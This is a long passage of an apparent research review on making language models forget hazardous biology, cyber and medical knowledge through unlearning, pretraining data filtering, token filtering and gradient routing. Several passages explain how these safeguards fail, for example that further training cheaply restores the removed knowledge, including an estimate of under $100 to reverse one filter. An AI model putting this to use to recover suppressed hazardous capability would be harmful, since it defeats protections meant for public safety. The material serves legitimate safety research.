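| Method | Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.81 | 0.00 | 36.04 | 35.54 |
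| ARIA | Gemma-3-1B | 32.21 | 0.00 | 35.89 | 34.53 |
| Activation redirection | Zephyr-7B | 43.10 | 26.47 | 58.90 | 58.05 |

ARIA's score of zero is lower than 26% and far below chance because its response, "I don't know," never matches an answer letter. The score shows that ARIA's classifier recognized practically every cybersecurity question, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered them. There was also little to suppress in either small model, since both started only about 7 points above guessing.

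ARIA's score stayed at or below 0.25% after rewording, repeated attempts and further training of the model. This suggests that the classifier doesn't depend only on particular keywords, but it may depend on something equally superficial. Li, Duan and colleagues examined harmless questions that ARIA had wrongly blocked and traced several errors to features that respond to the style of an answer. One was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which are common in the forget set and have no special connection with cybersecurity. The probes that flagged harmless requests because of their sentence form made a similar mistake.

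### Does a feature follow a concept or a wording?

A feature's label describes texts that activate it, but the feature may not activate on every text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often features fail to activate on similar text. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

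They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a small Gemma model. Most of the features they tested did well, but of 1,347 that looked clearly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, found 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the misses.

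Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay off in a passage about algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. For the same reason, a developer who suppresses a "biology" feature could miss the most specialized biology.

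The figures may be too optimistic about rare subjects because Tian and colleagues left out features that were seldom active or needed a long context. This removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders.

A feature with low sensitivity is narrower than its label, but one with high sensitivity may still be following a word rather than a concept. A new passage about watermelons will nearly always contain the word "watermelon", so a feature that responded only to that word would score almost perfectly. To tell whether a feature follows the word or the concept, researchers would need passages that describe the fruit without naming it, and others that use the name for something else, such as a colour. Farrell and colleagues' biology features have not been tested this way, so we don't know whether they follow biological ideas or biological vocabulary.

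### Sensitive attention heads

*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) searches for hazardous knowledge in attention heads. Tian and Zhou froze Zephyr-7B and attached an adjustable multiplier to the output of every head. They trained only the multipliers to improve the model's predictions on the WMDP biology forget set, with a penalty that kept most multipliers small. They treated the heads whose multipliers grew most as the most sensitive. Many of these heads were in layers 5 to 9 of the model's 32, and Tian and Zhou conclude that the processing of harmful knowledge is localized there.

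The conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The forget set consists of scientific papers, so heads that help predict it may be processing technical vocabulary or academic prose. Tian and Zhou do not report the same measurement on harmless biology papers. If that measurement identified the same heads, the map would show where the model processes scientific writing.

Tian and Zhou's method combines RMU with another kind of training at the selected heads, intended to make suppression last. They compared these heads with random ones from the same layer. The table gives unlearning effectiveness for each choice of heads, again measured as 100 minus the percentage accuracy on WMDP biology. The original model scored 35.4. The last two rows show the effectiveness that remained after a little training on the forget set and then after more.

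| Stage | Sensitive heads | Random quarter | Random half | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 70.1 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| After a little | 53.4 | 45.1 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| After more | 42.2 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 43.1 |

Before further training, a random quarter of the heads did almost as well as the selected ones. RMU alone did slightly better than either, at 70.9, so selecting heads contributed nothing to the initial suppression. The suppression did last longer with the selected heads than with random ones, but using every head in the layer worked slightly better still. This pattern fits Wang and Veitch's warning and gives little reason to believe that the knowledge is in the selected heads.

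### Different objectives for knowledge and toxicity

One procedure might not remove everything a model should lose, even if researchers could find it all. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue that dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different training objectives because models represent them differently. For knowledge, they modified RMU so that its losses compare only the direction of activations, not their length, and the balance between forgetting and retaining adjusts automatically during training.

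The same kind of loss reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. Probes for toxicity suggested why. They pointed in quite different directions at different layers, so a single target at one layer would miss much of it. Atil and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe at each of nine layers and used the forget loss

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i (h_i \cdot w_i)^2\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's activations at layer $i$ at the last token of a toxic text, and $w_i$ is the direction that the probe at that layer associates with toxicity. The loss is zero when the activations have no component in any of these directions. This version reduced toxic output by 6–24%.

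Their results on dangerous knowledge are less convincing. They combine forgetting and general accuracy in one score, where higher is better and zero usually means general accuracy has fallen to guessing. Their method raised the score from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.40 for ordinary RMU. The score rose only from 0.30 to 0.33 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it fell from 0.29 to 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B.

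The comparison supports the claim that toxicity needs its own objective. But Atil and colleagues count both factual and procedural information as dangerous knowledge, and they justify treating them as one thing by citing studies of factual recall. By their own reasoning, procedures might need a third objective. Their experiments can't show whether they do, because WMDP does not separate procedures from facts.

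### Why these methods mostly find facts

The tools are better suited to studying facts than procedural reasoning. Causal tracing needs a short prompt with one correct next word, such as "Seattle", so that researchers can measure how its probability falls and recovers. Advice about a slack dough can begin in dozens of acceptable ways, and its quality depends on whether the model connects the humid day, the flour and the length of the proof. No single name in the question leads to the answer. Hase and colleagues warn that their results cover only a basic form of factual knowledge and that other forms may behave differently.

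*Everything is Editable* (2024) tries to extend editing from short facts to longer, less structured passages. It argues that methods built around particular terms suit these passages poorly because the important terms are hard to find, which is plausible. It also argues that models do not store such knowledge locally, because edits worked about equally well whichever layers they changed. This was also true of short facts, and Wang and Veitch's experiment shows why it is weak evidence about storage. A successful edit in one place doesn't show that the knowledge is stored there, so successful edits in many places don't show that it is spread across them.

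The activation-redirection paper comes closest to a finding about reasoning. Its results depended more on the choice of layer for WMDP than for TOFU, which it attributes to WMDP testing higher-level reasoning and TOFU testing recall of memorized facts. This explanation could be right, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and question format, and the WMDP test used a different model.

To locate a procedure, researchers would have to disable a component and then test whether the model could diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They would also have to check that the model could still define the terms involved, and that disabling random components of the same size impaired its diagnosis less.

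## Filtering training documents with a keyword list

Unlearning, probes and localisation all start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, whereas pretraining data filtering removes documents before the model is trained on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose the documents with a list of biological terms, and the filter worked well. Its success does not by itself prove that the capability consists of those terms.

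The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A developer can't recall such a model after release, so any safeguard has to survive that training.

### Building the list

O'Brien and colleagues built the list from WMDP's biology forget set, which has 24,453 papers. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read 15,231 of them and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team then compared the forget papers with general biology papers and kept the 6,178 terms for which the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences.

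The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. In the main stage of training, this was 8.42% of the documents, or roughly 35 million out of 410 million. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed the matching documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, and removed only those the classifier flagged. This cut the share removed in the final stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier running in both stages.

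In tests, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it caught were hazardous. The 98% is weak evidence of how well the list catches hazardous content written in ordinary words. The test documents were scientific papers, those papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages that had already matched the list. The lectures and articles were written under instructions to keep all the technical terms. The test excluded web pages that explained a procedure without such terms, so we don't know how many of those pages stayed in the training data.

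Even when combined with the classifier, the filter wrongly removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested biology knowledge in two ways. One was the usual multiple-choice format. In the other, the model saw only the question, and the researchers scored each of the four answers by its average log probability per token:

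$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is token number $t$ of answer $a$, $a_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length stops long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. The model can't compare the options because they never appear together in its input.

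All figures in the table are percentages. Guessing would score 25% on the biology tests. The third column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Model | Biology, all questions | Biology, guessable questions removed | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
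| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown, even after the guessable questions were removed. Filtering could lower the hidden-options score only a little, since the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that test. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model of similar size, scored 46.3% on it.

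A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points in biology, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

They found no loss in unrelated abilities. The model trained with the strong filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, but that exam includes virology and other biology, where some loss is expected. A difference this small between separately trained models may also be due to chance.

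Few experiments like this are public. The team did its training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such work and that AI companies reveal very little about their own (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model.

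### Words find the documents, but whole documents go

The filter deleted whole documents that matched the list of terms. Deleting a paper removed its methods, quantities, failed attempts and explanations of what went wrong, as well as its terms. The filter would therefore lower the scores whether the capability consisted of terms or of procedures specific to the subject.

So the result supports the recognition claim but has no bearing on constitution, because the team did not delete the terms alone.

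*Bergson* (2026) introduces software for tracing what a model has learned back to its training data. It describes training the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the forget set, and estimating how much each token contributed to the model's biology score. Removing tokens chosen by these estimates raised the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens removed at random. A small part of the text evidently accounted for much of what the model learned. The influential tokens could be names, but they could also be quantities or the verbs in a method, so the figures alone don't support one view over the other.

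Anthropic's filtering study compares a list of names with other ways of finding documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried these classifiers:

- **Fine-tuned:** a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
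- **Prompted:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what to flag, in two versions with different rules.
- **Held-out loss:** a comparison between an ordinary model and one exposed to harmful text, which flags documents that the second model finds much easier to predict.
- **Word pairs:** a cheap classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Names:** a list of hazardous names, with each document scored by how densely they occur.

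They scored all but the name list on synthetic documents using F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so they used the fine-tuned classifier, both alone and combined with the prompted classifier or the name list.

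Adding the name list brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier already caught much of the text containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the results worse, despite its better F1 score, perhaps because real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents. At the setting they chose, the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. This removed a third of the model's margin above guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

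These training experiments never used the name list alone, so they don't show how well it would have worked. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much longer list alone and found that it lowered scores about as much as the list and classifier together. Both studies suggest that filtering by terms and filtering by meaning select mostly the same documents. This overlap is useful to a developer, but it makes document filtering a poor way to separate the effects of terms from those of meaning.

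### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Filtering holds up better than unlearning when someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The two approaches gave similar results at first. When the team then trained the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

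Circuit breaking, like RMU, seems to have hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it. The filtered models apparently had little to recover. This is better evidence of real ignorance than a low test score, but it doesn't show what the missing knowledge consisted of. Encyclopaedia articles contain few procedures resembling laboratory work, so training the filtered models on harmless laboratory protocols would have been a better test of whether a general procedural skill can fill the gap.

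The filtered models also resisted training on the forget set itself for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and it is only about 0.06% of the models' earlier training text. They expect good data to be the harder thing to obtain, given what WMDP cost to make.

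Filtering alone leaves a model far less resistant to learning the removed subject than developers can make it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to predict medical text badly. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model had to be trained on over 20 times as much of it as a model that had only been filtered. Filtering apparently leaves a model well prepared to learn medicine, perhaps because medicine shares so much of its language and reasoning with other subjects. However, the study measured next-word prediction, which doesn't separate vocabulary, facts and procedures.

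### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues also supplied the missing information to the models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract as well.

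The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They could read a technical passage on a subject almost absent from their training and use it to answer questions correctly. Filtering had removed information about the subject, but the models kept their general reading ability and at least the simple reasoning that the task required.

In this test, the user supplies the missing facts. Because all the models were the same size, we can't tell from their recovery whether the capability depends on terms or on reasoning. The passage also contained the answers, so the questions were too easy to reveal much about procedural reasoning.

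Circuit-broken models, by contrast, often failed even when given the answer. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, so it interferes with reading as well as recall. Combining it with filtering therefore made up for a weakness in each method, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this weakness by storing sensitive papers in a separate database and letting the model consult them only for trusted users. This would work only if the filtered model could still reason about what it read.

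### Scores that reward guessing

Much of this evidence depends on WMDP, but many of its questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% in biology. Farrell and colleagues had earlier noticed the same flaw and put the figure at 42%. Three capable models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, and the third column of the table above excludes those 405 as guessable.

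The filter had a larger effect on the guessable questions than on the rest. The unfiltered model got 73.3% of them right and the strongly filtered one 49.1%, a drop of 24 points, compared with about 8 on the other questions. If guessing needed only a sense of length and grammar, filtering should hardly have affected it. Perhaps guessing also takes enough familiarity with the field to sense which answer sounds right. The guessable questions may also be easier, in which case the unfiltered model knew more of the answers.

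O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping that a model taught falsehoods would resist learning the truth. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version changed the numbers, names and technical terms but still looked plausible to a non-expert. The other kept the main subject of each passage but replaced the information about it with misplaced facts from high-school cell biology. They mixed these texts into the final stage of training.

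The false texts slightly slowed later learning, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they raised scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology writing made the models more sensitive to biological concepts, and so better at using clues in the questions.

This suggests that familiarity with a field's language can raise a WMDP score even without true knowledge of the field, which is evidence against treating the score as a measure of capability. The explanation isn't certain, because the text wasn't entirely false. The instructions for the plausible version were to leave common knowledge unchanged, and some of what remained may have been useful.

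### Knowledge and propensities

Two other studies from 2025 found that removing bad text could make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on it. They then taught the models to refuse harmful requests, gave them some further training on school mathematics, and measured how often they still complied with harmful requests. A model trained on all of the text complied 38.8% of the time, while one trained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. Adding harmful text rewritten with context and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it further to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

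In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the forum 4chan to clean web text. When these posts made up 10% of the training data, the model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But the model also became easier to correct. Weakly steering its activations away from toxicity cut its score to 16.3, while the same steering cut the score of the model trained only on clean text to 36.3.

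They argue that a model has no separate direction in its activations for a rare concept, so steering the model away from that concept also disturbs other things. In a toy model, they found that a pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. Toxic data helped most at 10%, and larger amounts undid some of the benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile these results with their own by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being rude or complying with a harmful request. It needs no precise information, and a model can be insulting with words it learned from polite text. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. They therefore expect filtering to work for knowledge but not for propensities.

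To test this, they tried to make an unfiltered model and a filtered one from Maini and colleagues comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily. This fits the hypothesis but is hard to compare with the biology results because the models, filters and measures all differed. A better test would train two models on the same data, filtered for hazardous biology in one case and for toxicity in the other.

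Filtering a subject out of the training data may also make it harder to control how a model responds to questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained with whole documents removed had trouble learning to refuse medical questions without also refusing ordinary ones, and that removing individual tokens instead reduced this problem.

Procedural reasoning is a capability, like knowledge, but a model can learn it from a vast range of documents. For example, advice to change one thing at a time when something fails appears in writing on cookery, car repair and software as well as virology. If filtering works because few documents teach a hazardous subject, it should remove the facts of that subject but leave most of the model's procedural reasoning in place.

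Filtering can prevent a model from learning a procedure when the examples are easy to separate. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on ordinary English and arithmetic problems, but replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English. When they later trained it on the missing operations, it learned them far more slowly than a model that had already learned them before being trained to copy the filtered model's answers. Evidently, learning to add and subtract had not taught the filtered model to multiply and divide. But the researchers had generated the problems themselves and knew exactly which ones involved multiplication, whereas nobody could label every passage that teaches a model how to diagnose a failure.

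### Proteins, where there are no words to list

Filtering can work without a distinctive vocabulary, as an October 2026 experiment shows. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. During training, the model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings. Viruses and other organisms use the same small alphabet, so no letter marks a protein as viral.

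The team therefore used the organism labels in a protein database to choose which proteins to remove. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest filter they used in training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

In one test, models predicted how mutations change a protein's function or stability. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 but barely changed scores on other proteins.

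The comparison across model sizes is more informative about general skill, which did not make up for missing data in this setting. Between the smallest and the largest model, scores on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. On viral proteins, they rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. A larger filtered model was therefore as good at the general task as an unfiltered one, but only part of its improvement carried over to viruses. Narrower filters mostly affected only the families they removed, which also suggests that much of the knowledge is specific to each family.

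Training on the removed proteins reversed nearly all of the loss, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and the expertise to use it.

Training on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability. After training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model recovered a third of its deficit on a separate set of viral tests, which contained no close relatives of the training proteins. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better. The filtered model could therefore learn part of the missing ability from other proteins, but the rest apparently depended on viral data. However, a protein model doesn't plan experiments or work out why they failed, so the balance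 could be quite different for a language model helping someone in a laboratory.

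## Filtering single tokens and reserving parameters during training

A document filter deletes a subject's terms and procedures together, so it can't separate their effects. Filtering single tokens comes closer to separating them, because the rest of the document stays in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, uses this method and is the most direct test available of what a model loses when a subject's terms are removed from otherwise intact text.

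The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because models large enough to have dangerous capabilities were too expensive to train. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, medical devices, physiology and disease, but not public health, psychology or animal behaviour.

### Two ways to hide a token

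Rathi and Radford tested two ways of treating words that a classifier marks as forbidden. If the forbidden subject were sourdough, for example, the classifier would mark "feed the levain with flour" in the training sentence "Before breakfast, feed the levain with flour, then walk the dog."

In loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores how well it predicts the marked words. The training loss is

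$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model is not trained to write "levain", but it is trained to write "then walk the dog" after text about a levain. If a later, unmarked sentence mentions a sour smell in the kitchen, the model can also learn that "levain" tends to come before "sour".

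In removal, the developer ignores the same predictions and also replaces every marked token with a placeholder. The model's input becomes "Before breakfast," then a row of placeholders, then "then walk the dog". The placeholders show where text is missing and roughly how long it was, but the input never includes the word or the instruction. The drawback is that the model has less coherent text for learning everything else.

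### Marking phrases as well as keywords

Nobody had a large collection of text with a medical or non-medical label on every token, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma model. Language models described the autoencoder's features and picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were each four standard deviations above their average activation on it. They also counted a token next to a medical one if any of the features was active on it, and repeated this second step until it added no more tokens.

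The second rule was meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword list would catch only "catheter". It therefore removes much of a procedure's wording along with its terms. The experiment tests what happens when a model loses both a subject's terms and its instructions but keeps the general text around them, rather than what happens when it loses the terms alone.

Running the autoencoder over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a classifier on its labels that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because it may need the words on both sides of "virus" to tell a medical article from one about computer security. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, and its labels differed from the autoencoder's on about 11% of tokens.

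The labels also show that medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore leaves a lot of medical text in the training data and removes a lot of non-medical text.

### What the filtered models lost

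Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text, either unfiltered or filtered by document, by loss masking or by removal. They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

$C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Token filtering was also more selective. Across models with 521 million weights trained with different amounts of text removed, it harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same harm to performance on medicine.

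The figure of 7,000 implies more precision than the measurement of the loss supports. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the comparison seems to extend the curve for unfiltered models well below the smallest one. A model that was never trained to predict a word will also give it a tiny probability, so its error on medical text will be high however much else it has learned. Even so, the gap between 7,000 and 30 is far too large for these problems to explain.

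Multiple-choice exams avoid part of the vocabulary problem because the model only has to choose an answer. After some training on harmless multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on an Indian medical entrance exam and an American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

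The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude judged the answers. Token filtering cut the share of correct answers tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. The shares of relevant and fluent answers fell three- or fourfold. Answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

In published answers, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. The model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it produced a step-by-step guide that recommended cleaning and maintaining the lung regularly and keeping it out of the sun.

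The lung guide has the form of a procedure, presumably learned from advice about looking after other things, but none of the knowledge that would make it useful. This is decent evidence that general procedural text can't replace text on the subject, at least in a model this small. But a model with 1.8 billion weights can't reason well about anything, so tests on these models can't show whether strong reasoning could make up for missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suspect that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool retrieves.

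The filtered models also lost fluency, and some of their answers just repeated a word such as "bacteria". A person who knows no medicine can still write a grammatical sentence about it. The models were partly breaking down on unfamiliar text, as models do after unlearning, so their wrong answers may understate how much they could have worked out.

### Recognition without competence

Although the filtered models couldn't use medical knowledge, they could still tell medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model's activations to classify single tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes on filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

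They then trained the chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. A model can therefore learn to decline questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models are distinguishing words they were trained on from words they weren't. A reader with no French could similarly pick the French sentences out of an English book without being able to tell a recipe from a poem. To test this explanation, Rathi and Radford trained probes on models with 61 million parameters to distinguish two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease. These probes should also have worked well if the filtered models had some understanding of medicine, but they did much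 worse on token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one.

This is the clearest evidence that the recognition claim can hold without the constitution claim. A probe can apparently work from unfamiliarity alone. But the probe learned from about two million labelled tokens, so some of the ability to recognize medicine comes from the probe.

### Retraining after filtering and after RMU

To test how thoroughly each method had removed medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. One of the models had been trained on all the text and then put through RMU. The table shows how much text the models with 1.8 billion weights needed, as a multiple of the amount the RMU model needed.

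| Method | Retraining text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU looked best before retraining, with a much higher error on medical text than any filtered model. Most of that error disappeared within a few steps of retraining, which is another sign that RMU mainly hides knowledge. The filtered models improved gradually, as if they were learning the subject for the first time. Larger models needed proportionally less retraining under every method, and the drop with model size was steepest for RMU.

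Document filtering did only a little better than RMU, probably because the documents it kept still contained so much medicine. The comparison between loss masking and removal is more informative about terms. Both methods left the same predictions out of the loss, and they differed only in that loss masking let the model read the medical words. Reading them made later learning about four times faster. So a model can learn something useful from terms and instructions that it sees only as context for other words.

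### Knowledge and influence

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would find tokens that improve medical capability. These tokens may differ, since a passage about narrowing down the cause of an engine fault might help a model diagnose patients but contains nothing medical for the classifier to mark. They say that some highly influential tokens could go undetected because their influence is hard to trace.

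The results partly ease this worry, because the filtered models did very badly at medicine even though passages like those on engine faults all stayed in the training data. But those passages may still have taught a general skill of diagnosis that the models couldn't apply without medical facts. Giving the missing facts to filtered models of different sizes would have tested this.

Removing the text that the Bergson software estimated to be most influential had some success on biology. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes ranking 25,000 documents used for further training by their estimated influence on a model's behaviour, removing the top 10%, and training again. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing random documents. The post deals with behaviours learned late in training, so the method might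 do better on knowledge, but it may not find the text that teaches a skill.

Even the simpler classifier has to be accurate, and filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by marking many more tokens, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

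### Assigning text to particular weights

Developers can control which weights learn from hazardous text instead of removing the text. Training involves calculating a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or reduces chosen gradients for chosen text, so that only some of the weights learn from it. Developers can later delete those weights. With gradient routing, developers choose where the knowledge will go during training, whereas other methods search for it in a finished model.

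In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights so that learning to predict the token "California" could affect only one number in the activations of 13 of the 20 layers. After training, "California" was the token most closely associated with that number. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". Increasing the number made the model write about California.

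They call this effect absorption, meaning that routing a narrow set of examples also draws in related material. If it holds for hazardous subjects, a developer who routes a few terms may also capture many that are missing from the list. Some of the effect may occur because models tend to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways even without routing. All the leading tokens were place names or fragments of them, so the experiment shows that routing some terms also captures related terms, but it gives no evidence that this captures procedures.

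### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In selective gradient masking, a later version of gradient routing, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Call the reserved weights $\theta_f$ and the rest $\theta_r$. In the simplest form of training, a passage $x$ labelled as belonging to the subject changes them as follows:

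$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f} L(x), \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

Here $L(x)$ is the model's error on the passage, $\nabla_{\theta_f} L(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the reserved weights, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The model uses all its weights to predict the passage, but training on it updates only the reserved weights.

For some passages that are clearly about other subjects, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. On all remaining text, the whole model trains normally. At the end of training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

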